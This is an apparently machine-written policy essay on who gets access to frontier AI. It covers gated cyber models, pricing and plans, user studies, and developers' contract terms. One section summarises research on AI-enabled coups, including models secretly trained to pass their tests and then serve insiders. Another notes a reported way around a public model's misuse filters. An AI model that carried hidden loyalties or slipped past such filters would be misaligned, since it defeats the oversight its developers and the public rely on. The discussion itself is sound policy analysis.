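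Missing training data is harder to notice, because the model works without it. Smith and colleagues report that users found DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square, a refusal people can discover by asking. People are less likely to discover that a model was trained on one-sided sources about a subject they don't know well, and without the data they cannot look for the cause or rebuild the model differently. Fully open projects show that developers can publish training data. The Allen Institute for AI releases powerful language models with all their components, and researchers at MIT did the same with Boltz-1, a scientific model that matched the state of the art. Smith and colleagues add that such projects usually attract less attention and use than the large companies' models.

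## Deciding who is admitted to the most capable models

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can offer gated access, which is hosted access limited to users it has approved. Gated access matters most for frontier models whose abilities help attackers as much as defenders, because early access gives either side a lead. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help.

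### How a gate works

The developer first chooses which ability to restrict. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking. Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which a US government testing centre uses to measure how well models attack software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest public model from another US developer, scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Anthropic withheld the whole model, so the public could not use it for unrelated work either.

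Glasswing began with 12 launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that it did not name. Partners could use the model only for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's terms already excluded companies that were based in China or Russia or had majority owners there.

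On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic selected them by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that in most cases an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours the makers of very widely used software over a firm that runs the records of a few regional hospitals, where an attack would affect far fewer people but might be just as serious for each patient.

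The developer must then verify applicants' identities and check that they can protect the model from theft. Glasswing's new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. After admitting applicants, the developer monitors their requests for uses outside the permitted purpose.

Finally, the developer decides when to widen access or lift the restrictions on it. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. It said general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

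A week later, Anthropic released the model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had the same base model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with added filters. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the filters detected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was now restricting particular abilities instead of the whole model, so most people could use most of the new model without applying, but the restrictions depended on the filters. Three days after the release, Amazon told White House officials about a way around them, and a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw both models temporarily.

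Anthropic kept separate models for the public and for approved users when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches. By the end of that month it had also paused the general release of newer frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Glasswing started as a list of partners for one model, but by December 2026 Anthropic was running a layered system, with a filtered model for the public, a less restricted one for approved users and newer models that the public could not use.

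### Admission by identity

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relies more on verifying applicants' identities than on selecting important organisations. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that individuals can verify their identity online, while companies apply through their OpenAI representative. Independent security researchers, who were left out of Glasswing's launch, can therefore apply.

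OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. At the default level, GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and offers a scanner instead. At the second level, the model gives a verified defender a working exploit to check that her own server is safe, but declines to run it against a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, runs the exploit against the live website as well.

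OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Restricting access to it therefore withheld less from the public than Glasswing did in April, since anyone could use the underlying model for other work. However, this approach depends on OpenAI catching impostors and hijacked accounts. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant logins.

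OpenAI can still refuse applicants who pass verification. It considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider security field, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. It also forbids approved users from reselling their access or building it into products for customers. A bank can use the programme to test its own systems, but a start-up cannot sell the bank a testing service that runs on it. The rule stops unapproved people from gaining access through an approved account, and it also reserves the business of supplying those abilities for OpenAI.

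### What early access did for Glasswing's partners

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, measures the value of admission. He compared 13 admitted firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. For each firm, he counted the software flaws made public each month from October 2025 to September 2026. He then calculated how much faster the partners' counts grew after the launch than the Chinese firms' did. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as firm size. It assumes that both groups' counts would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

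The estimate was 0.784 on a natural logarithmic scale, which means the partners' disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.19 relative to the Chinese firms'. Before the launch, a partner disclosed 29 flaws a month on average, and the estimate implies about 36 more. Mosk repeated several of the tests with 26 large firms from outside China.

| What Mosk measured at the partners | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
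|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40%, to May only |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | up about 150% | – |
| Share exploited within one month | down about two-thirds | no significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | no significant change | down about two-thirds |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | down about 70% | down about 60% |
| Number exploited | – | no significant change |

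The right-hand column is a reason for some caution about the headline figure. Part of the difference is due to timing. Some of the 26 firms may have joined in June, so Mosk had to end that comparison before the partners' disclosures rose most. The Chinese firms are also much smaller, averaging less than one disclosure a month. When he kept only 27 well-known Chinese technology firms, the increase was about 90 per cent. Adding Russian firms did not change the result, but the nine he could include had only 10 flaws between them, so the finding is essentially about China.

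Whatever its exact size, the increase did not consist of trivial bugs. It included flaws that attackers could use remotely without a password and flaws that no automatic test can confirm. Credited finds by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Vendors also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The work of fixing flaws may still have held the partners back. Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that AI makes suspected flaws easy to find, which leaves a shortage of people to check them, fix them and release the fixes. Mozilla could fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 because it had a team and a release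 system ready. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings gains less from the same model.

Glasswing also affected people who were not given access to the model. Many security researchers earn bounties by reporting flaws to large companies. After the launch, those who had specialised entirely in the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that specialism, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were just as likely to remain active. Mosk interprets this as a move to software where they did not have to compete with the model, which would spread some of the benefit beyond the partners. The drop amounts to only about one report per researcher every two years among those who had mainly worked on the partners' code, and part of it may continue an earlier trend. Total outside reports to the partners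 rose, mostly from newcomers.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public. The share of the partners' flaws that were zero-days fell by more than half, but their number did not fall. The 13 firms had about four a month, while their total disclosures rose from roughly 380 a month to 850, which cut the share from 1.05 to 0.47 per cent. Mosk calls the lower probability of exploitation "suggestive rather than established". He found no sign that attackers used the extra flaws, though his data could not rule out a moderate change in either direction. Any real fall in zero-days might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed many of the 2026 ones before April.

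The whole study has two further limits. Anthropic chose partners with large codebases and strong security teams, and such firms might have outpaced others for reasons other than access. Mosk found no sign of this in the months before access or in a mock launch a year earlier. He also observed only what firms disclosed. Some flaws remain secret, and Chinese law restricts what firms and researchers may share abroad. The data don't show whether users installed the repairs.

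The security benefit is therefore well supported for finding and repairing flaws, but unproven for attacks. The same numbers are evidence of unequal advantage, because the partners removed hidden flaws about twice as fast as the excluded firms. Those firms had Chinese AI models, so the comparison measures what a frontier model adds over weaker tools. Mosk likens the arrangement to an export control set by a private company.

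### Who is protected, and who decides

Anthropic's argument for restricting access is about timing. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If the makers of important software use the model first, they can repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Immediate general release would have given the model to attackers and defenders on the same day, which favors attackers because they need only one serious flaw that defenders haven't fixed.

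Such abilities have spread quickly, as predicted. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws in a slightly larger version of ExploitGym, and by August the open model GLM-5.3 had managed 130. The test conditions may have differed, but Mythos Preview's head start evidently lasted months rather than years.

One objection is that a private company should not decide who gets to prepare. Even a simple rule, such as admitting credible defenders first, raises foreign policy questions. An American company may think of the firms whose software Americans use, while citizens of a smaller country may trust their national cybersecurity agency more. If two governments claim the same territory, or an elected government starts jailing its opponents, the company takes sides whether it grants or refuses access. Anthropic can reply that someone had to decide quickly and that it consulted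 the US government before the June expansion. But that consultation gave other countries no say, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no way for rejected applicants to appeal.

Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, found no African government, network operator or university among the programme's members. Anthropic hasn't named most of them, so he cannot rule out an African partner, but the known names are overwhelmingly American. His main worry is that African defenders cannot use the model while access is restricted, whereas attackers will need nobody's approval once similar models spread. Africa is also short of the specialists whom AI could assist. According to the latest national counts, from 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985.

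Excluded countries still get some protection through the products they buy. A phone in Nairobi that runs Google's Android receives Google's fixes even though no Kenyan organisation is a partner. But those fixes don't cover software that a local mobile-money company wrote for itself. Much of the underlying network is also unprotected by this route, because Huawei built an estimated 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks and Anthropic bars Huawei from its models. Gorsky recommends steps African states could take within months, including joining international arrangements for sharing threat information and negotiating directly with the developers.

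The Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy think tank, argues that restricting access entrenches a few companies and US agencies. It expects open models to catch up within a year anyway, so it wants governments to focus on making systems easier to repair and harder to break. The US administration, however, had proposed cutting $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency for 2027. Stimson's objection applies less to Glasswing than to access restrictions in general, because Glasswing was itself a programme to repair systems. Pesoli and colleagues argue for keeping alternatives on practical grounds, because defenders who depend on a few frontier suppliers are exposed to their prices, admission rules and changes of mind.

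The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and supporters of restricted access can point out that most of the model's abilities reached the public within two months. But if a developer restricts each new model until the next one is ready, the public never has the strongest model and the same partners are always ahead. A developer could limit this by publishing in advance the condition for ending a restriction. One sensible condition would be the release of an equally capable open model, since denying defenders access would then no longer keep the ability from attackers.

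### When a small group has the strongest AI to itself

The objections so far concern unequal protection. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more extreme danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. People who attempt this have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that match human experts could do much of that work, so a leader who controlled them would need fewer accomplices.

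"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it passes its tests and later acts on their behalf. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses everyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

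Admission rules most directly affect the risk that one group will have exclusive access to the best AI. Other companies, security agencies and investigators normally have tools similar to those of a group planning a coup, so they can detect the plan or resist it. If only the group has the best AI, its opponents will have weaker tools, and its advantage may grow as it uses that AI to build a better one. "AI-Enabled Coups" therefore recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, set rules against misuse that also bind insiders, and audit models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

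The argument depends on how far ahead one group can get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. While that remains true, anyone trying to seize power would face opponents with nearly equal AI. But a few months could matter much more if AI greatly accelerates research, or if they need only one successful attack on military or communications systems.

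Glasswing partly follows the advice. About 200 organisations can use the restricted model, including companies that compete with one another, which is far safer than exclusive access. But they may use it only for defence, and Anthropic can end their access, so they would be a weak check on Anthropic. A better safeguard would give comparable AI to bodies with different interests, such as a rival developer, an official auditor and technical staff working for a legislature, on terms that no single company could cancel. This conflicts with the safety case for restricting access, since each new holder is another possible source of leaks. The conflict is manageable because this check needs perhaps a dozen capable bodies, whereas general release would add millions of users.

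### The developer's own head start

The developer can use a new model before anyone it admits, however fair the admission list is. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches, says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The company lost sales by waiting, but during such a delay its staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had received internal data from Anthropic, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI.

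In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to steer safely. Anthropic will therefore wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a much more capable model to advance the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

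Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 June, 92 days later. Without a waiting period, the developer can use the model for capabilities research for all 92 days before outsiders get it. The 14-day rule would leave 78 of those days, and a 90-day rule would leave 2. The 90-day rule would therefore remove almost all of the research advantage, unless the developer also postponed the release. Neither rule requires a developer to give outsiders access sooner, and Amodei presents the purpose as preventing runaway self-improvement, not ensuring fairness to competitors.

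Outsiders also have trouble checking compliance. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between forbidden capabilities research and exempt safety research, which can look much the same. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could serve both. Amodei wants all frontier companies to accept evaluators with employee-like access, who could inspect such cases if their mandate covered them.

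Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but considers its measures inadequate. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. No country's lead is that long, so in his view only an international agreement could achieve it. On the narrower question of who benefits first from a new model, even a short enforced wait has some value, because it gives every rival the same number of extra days.

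### Who else could run the gate

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers run by regulators or national AI safety institutes, as an alternative to the expert body that Shevlane suggested. The lowest tier covers models for learning, with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone could download or use anonymously. The middle tier covers models for research and business. Users would register, and the controls would tighten as capability rises. The top tier covers frontier models. Only vetted organisations could use them, through a service that logs every request, and nobody could publish their weights.

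An institute would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would set the tier. A moderately capable AI agent would be in the middle tier based on capability alone, but its autonomy could move it to the top tier if it can act for long periods with authority to make outside transactions. The developer could not lower that tier by describing the agent as educational.

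Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide who gets access. Developers can assign tiers quickly, but no independent party checks their decisions. Laws carry authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body, with an international standards organisation publishing common criteria. Such a body would have no sales to protect and could explain its decisions publicly. It would still have to interpret vague tests such as "legitimate need", and a national institute might favour its own country's firms, much as Anthropic's terms do. The ban on publishing frontier weights would also stop the release of the strongest open models wherever it applied, while developers elsewhere could keep releasing theirs.

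Amodei's legislative outline gives public bodies a different role. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or even internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A company with permission to proceed could still choose its partners, so these powers address the safety concern about gated access better than the concern about private power.

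Developers and regulators could also divide the work. The developer runs the computers and sees the requests, so it is best placed to verify users and watch for misuse. An outside body could set the admission criteria, hear appeals and decide when the restrictions should end. A mobile-money company that a developer had turned away could then appeal to a body with no commercial interest in the decision.

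## Making AI affordable and easy to use

When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download in 2024, few people had the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) calculates that the model needs 12 Nvidia H100 chips to handle its longest inputs at its original precision. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone cost about $300,000. Someone who only wanted to try the model could use a hosted copy for $5 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text about four characters long). At that rate, $300,000 would pay for 60 billion input tokens.

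### What people need besides a release

*Beyond Release* distinguishes a model's availability from people's access to it, and divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to host, use or adapt a model. Technical usability depends on interfaces, APIs and documentation, the skill they require, and rules about users' age and country. Utility is whether the model can do what a particular person needs, in their language and with the kind of material they have.

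A failure in one of these can cancel success in the others. Solaiman and colleagues compared two open and two closed models that led a public ranking in early 2025. Llama was listed as supporting 8 languages and DeepSeek v3 about 70, including Amharic and Zulu. A shopkeeper who speaks only Zulu would have had little use for Llama, even if it were free. Neither open model accepted images, though, so she would have had to type out an invoice that GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read from a photograph. She also couldn't tell from a list of languages how well a model writes any of them.

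A chat window lets people use a model without programming, but somebody has to build one for a model released as open weights. A developer can also restrict access in a country or region by blocking its internet addresses or excluding it in the terms of use. Solaiman and colleagues warn that people there then miss out on skills as well as benefits.

Easier access also helps people with bad intentions. An interface that lets a nurse use AI without learning to code lets a fraudster do the same, and low prices remove a deterrent to generating harmful material in bulk. Monitoring users also costs more as their number grows. These are reasons for a developer to widen access gradually, but they matter less for a weak model than for one that can break into computers.

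### What each plan buys

Anthropic's plans for individuals show how a developer rations a hosted model. The prices below come from Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), and the details of what each plan includes come from Anthropic's comparison of the plans. Fable is Anthropic's strongest public model, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

| | Free | Pro | Max | Ultra |
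|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $20 | $100 | $200 |
| Weekly use, relative to Pro | Limited | 1× | 5× | 10× |
| Strongest model included | Sonnet | Opus | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit |
| Monthly API credit | None | None | $100 | $200 |
| Priority at busy times | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Weekly use is priced at the same rate on all three paid plans, $20 for an amount equal to Pro's allowance. The more expensive plans also include Fable, API credit and priority access. Pro subscribers can use Fable only by buying usage credits on top of their plan.

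Customers can't easily tell how much work they are buying. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives usage limits as multiples of the Pro plan's rather than in tokens, and says the company may add other limits at its discretion. The stated reasons are managing capacity and keeping access fair. A developer with too few chips has to turn some requests away, but a customer who doesn't know her allowance in tokens will have trouble proving that it has shrunk.

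### What one agent task costs

Through the API, a customer pays for every token. Consider an AI agent that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000, which might be a long session of repairing software. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written:

2 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $8 + $4 = $12

An agent works in many steps and usually sends the model the whole history again at each one, so most of those two million tokens are repeats. The developer can store text it has already processed (a technique called prompt caching) and charge far less for reading it again. Say 400,000 of the tokens are new and the other 1.6 million are repeats. On Opus, storing the new text costs $5 per million and rereading it costs $0.20:

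0.4 × $5 + 1.6 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $20 = $2.00 + $0.32 + $4.00 = $6.32

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $24.00 | $12.32 |
| Opus 5.5 | $12.00 | $6.32 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $6.00 | $3.16 |
| Haiku 5.5, each request under 100,000 tokens | $0.30 | $0.17 |

The choice of model affects cost more than anything else, since Haiku, if it can do the task, does it for about a seventieth of Fable's price. Prices also fall quickly. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20 per cent in November, from $10 to $8 per million tokens read and from $50 to $40 per million written. The same task cost $30 on the previous version without caching.

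Someone who gives Opus one such task every working day, 22 a month, would pay $264 through the API, or $139 with caching. The $100 Max subscription would cover the same work if the tasks fit within its limits, which they very probably do. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison found that over 30 days his own $100 Claude plan had supplied $1,199.79 worth of tokens at API prices, and his $100 OpenAI plan another $980.37. A subscriber who reaches the limits can continue at standard API rates, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

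Other estimates support this. Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks until each plan hit its weekly cap, and priced the tokens at API rates. SemiAnalysis concluded that a $200 Claude plan could consume $8,000 worth of tokens, though few customers reach that maximum. On the blog of the software company Upbound, Tabbara calculated that the median engineer there had usage worth about 7 times the price of a seat. The heaviest user's usage in June was worth $6,470, or 52 times the price, while some engineers barely used the service.

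These figures don't measure the developer's loss, because API prices include whatever margin the developer earns. A subscriber who uses $1,200 worth of tokens at list price costs less than that to serve. According to a Forbes report relayed by The Decoder, a $200 Claude Code plan could consume about $5,000 in computing, up from $2,000 the year before. That estimate is closer to actual cost, but it comes from people who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending, and one of those analyses was by Cursor, which competes with Claude Code.

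### A builder up against a subscription

The gap matters for power because builders such as Cursor sell coding tools in competition with the developers whose models they buy. If such a builder served the customer from the example above, who runs 22 Opus tasks a month, it would owe Anthropic $139 a month for her usage, even with caching. If it charged her $100 to match the Max plan, it would lose $39 on her each month before paying its own staff.

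Anthropic pays only what it costs to run the model. Assuming for illustration that this is half the API price, the same customer would cost Anthropic about $70 and leave a profit of $30. The developer can therefore make money at a retail price at which an equally efficient builder loses money, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. This can happen even if the developer charges every builder the same API price, so rules against charging customers different prices wouldn't prevent it.

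The subsidies have an innocent explanation. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes the plans as heavily subsidised but a sensible way to win customers. Light users also help to pay for heavy ones, and a builder can use its own customers' fees in the same way. Cursor subsidises its users, though less than Anthropic does, and it loses money on consumer plans but makes a profit on business plans. But a builder can't match for long the subsidies of a company that also earns money from the builder's own purchases.

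The builder can send easy steps to a cheaper model, charge by use, or accept slower answers in return for Anthropic's 50 per cent batch discount. Customers can also use their own Claude plan in some third-party apps, so that the work counts against their subscription and the builder pays nothing for it. That arrangement could still change. Anthropic announced changes to it and then paused them on 15 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says only that nothing has changed "for now". A builder whose prices depend on the arrangement should know what it would charge if the pause ended.

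Pressure is also easing on builders who sell to large companies. Willison notes that enterprise customers now pay API prices, and The Business Times' *The end of tokenmaxxing?* reports a general move from flat fees to charging by usage. OpenAI is also narrowing the gap between subscription and API prices. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is returning with a change* reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of usage included in its $200 plan, measured at API prices, and also halved the API prices of two GPT-6 models. Subscribers who use those models can do about as much work as before, while builders pay half as much for them. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the product, expects the gap to keep shrinking.

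### Who uses AI

The two best sources on users are developers' 2025 studies of their own customers. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming, used software to classify more than a million conversations without any person reading them. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT. In May, use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Fast growth from a low base can still leave a wide gap, and the growth figures are weak evidence of how much each person uses the service.

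To compare occupations, the researchers matched about 130,000 users to employment records. Work accounted for 57 per cent of messages from people in computer-related jobs and 40 per cent from those in non-professional jobs. These figures measure what existing users do with ChatGPT, not what share of each occupation uses it. The study covered only consumer plans, so it missed employees with company accounts, who are probably better paid than average.

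Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 examined a million Claude conversations and divided each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1 per cent higher income per head was associated with about 0.7 per cent higher use per head. More than a third of the conversations concerned computing and mathematical tasks, though these may come from students and hobbyists as well as programmers. Claude is unavailable in China and some other countries, so they don't appear as low users.

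The two studies' results differ largely because ChatGPT has a huge free audience and is used mostly for things unrelated to work, whereas Claude attracts programmers. ChatGPT's figures are more useful to a policy-maker who wants to know whether poorer people are catching up, but neither study recorded users' own incomes or whether they had alternatives.

### Does wide use distribute power?

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* predicted that democratised access would lead to "decentralized power", among other benefits. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

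OpenAI has since called for more than access. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, and committed OpenAI to the second. He wrote that giving everyone access is not enough, because key decisions about AI must also be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

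In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI wants many companies to succeed, with no sole winner, according to a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. OpenAI's essay also calls for shared safety standards, so that a cautious company doesn't lose out to a reckless one.

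The objection is that people who depend on one provider can do more but have no say over the tool they rely on. In the terms set out earlier, the provider has democratised use but not governance. Using ChatGPT to contest an eviction strengthens a tenant's position against her landlord, for example, but gives her no power over OpenAI, which can change the model's answers on housing law or move the useful version to a more expensive plan.

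Ball (2026) extends this worry in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, although he works for OpenAI (the views are his own). AI could remove a ruler's need for workers' taxes as well as for cooperative soldiers, as in the coup scenarios described earlier. If data centres supplied the revenue instead, people could keep the vote and still lose their leverage, which a personal assistant does not restore. Ball wants people to have access to their tools and control over them, but he rejects complete decentralisation because power would also be badly balanced if any individual could easily harm millions.

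A defender of OpenAI can answer that power over one's landlord, employer or local council is real power, and that it matters to most people more often than a vote on a chatbot's rules. Even without a vote, users can leave, and the threat of their leaving has already changed what developers do. Megalaa and colleagues found that OpenAI's generous resets of its usage limits helped it win over programmers, and that Anthropic repeatedly withdrew proposed cuts to its subscription plans to avoid a public backlash.

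This is a good reply for prices and limits, but it works less well for free users, whose departure costs a developer little revenue, and hardly at all for decisions that every developer makes alike. If all of them refuse the same kind of question, switching won't help. Competition also can't supply the democratic decisions that OpenAI asks for. *Our principles* names no body that would make them. Altman says the company may at times trade some empowerment for more resilience, and promises to be transparent about such changes, but users would need a binding outside process to have a part in deciding them.

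Wide use of AI spreads power among users and strengthens them against third parties. Whether it also limits the provider's power depends on how easily users can switch to an alternative.

### When cheap access goes wrong

A rising number of users is a warning sign if most of them have no alternative. Global market shares can hide this, because five chatbots may compete in English while only one writes decent Amharic. Developers or regulators should therefore count how many free users in each country and language could get a comparable service elsewhere without paying. If almost none could, those users depend on their provider, even if it is generous.

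Another danger is that access becomes more expensive or disappears after people have come to rely on it. The Business Times compares the shift towards metered pricing to Uber's retreat from subsidised rides, and quotes Altman's vision of AI as a utility that "people buy … from us on a meter". OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers, then later announced the plan's return. Such changes aren't proof of bad faith, since computing costs money. Advertising, which OpenAI has begun to introduce, can help keep a free tier going, but it gives the company a reason to please advertisers as well as users. A subsidy is easier to trust when the developer says how long it will last and gives customers enough notice to switch providers.

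AI companies already often reserve their strongest models for the customers who pay most. A free Claude user gets neither Opus nor Fable. Privacy defaults also differ, since individuals must opt out if they don't want Anthropic to train models on their chats, while business plans exclude this by default. Stronger models cost more to run, so some gap is unavoidable, but the harm depends on how long free users wait. If today's best model reaches the free tier within a year, poorer users get the same capabilities late. If the gap keeps growing, a law firm on the top plan will face opponents who can never afford an equal assistant. Developers could publish this delay for each new model, just as researchers already track how far open models trail closed ones.

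## Setting the terms for companies that build on a model

A builder's contract with a developer sets the price, what the builder may make, how soon its access to the model can end, what happens if another company buys the builder, who can learn from its data and whether it will get the next model. Large builders negotiate these terms, while small ones mostly click to accept the developer's standard terms.

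### What builders may not make

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid some kinds of competition, but Anthropic's ban is the widest. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, customers need Anthropic's approval to use the models "to build a competing product or service", train a competing model or resell access. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bans only the use of outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, and a reseller's copy from May 2026 has the same clause. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to develop models that compete with the Gemini API, or to extract or replicate Google's models.

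The difference matters to a small firm that sells solicitors a contract-checking tool. OpenAI's and Google's clauses let it compete with any app those companies make, as long as it doesn't develop a rival model. Anthropic's clause became a threat to such firms in February 2026, when Anthropic released its own tools for legal work. The Brookings article *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that Anthropic could now decide that a legal app built on Claude is a prohibited competitor. This could happen even if the firm hadn't changed its product, because Anthropic's terms make no exception for products that are older than its own. Google (2021) told users of its APIs that it might develop products that compete with theirs.

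All three companies' terms rule out distillation, even though Anthropic and OpenAI assign ownership of their models' outputs to the customer. Suppose the firm has stored 100,000 answers about contracts. OpenAI's agreement lets it use them to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's own service, or to train a model that sorts documents by type, provided the firm doesn't distribute or sell that model. But it may not use them to train a general drafting model that competes with OpenAI's, so it can't use its outputs to replace the OpenAI models its product runs on.

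Developers have a fair argument for this ban. Distillation lets a rival copy some of a frontier model's abilities for much less than the original cost to train, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the ban closes one of the cheaper ways for a builder to become a developer. It also restrains honest customers more than dishonest ones, because distillation requests can look like ordinary use.

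### How soon the supply can end

The table compares Anthropic's terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, lists a newer OpenAI version in force since 1 January 2026, so some details may have changed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice at any time | Generally only at the end of the agreed term |
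| Ending it after a serious breach | 30 days to put it right | 30 days to put it right |
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected breach, security risk, legal bar, material rise in costs, loss of a vendor | Breach, legal duty, security emergency |
| New prices | After 30 days | After 14 days |
| New terms | After 30 days | After 30 days if the change is material; signed order forms are exempt |
| Transfer of the contract to a buyer of the customer's business | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed with 30 days' notice |

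OpenAI's customers are safer during a fixed term, though the term may be short. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the main agreement wherever the two conflict.

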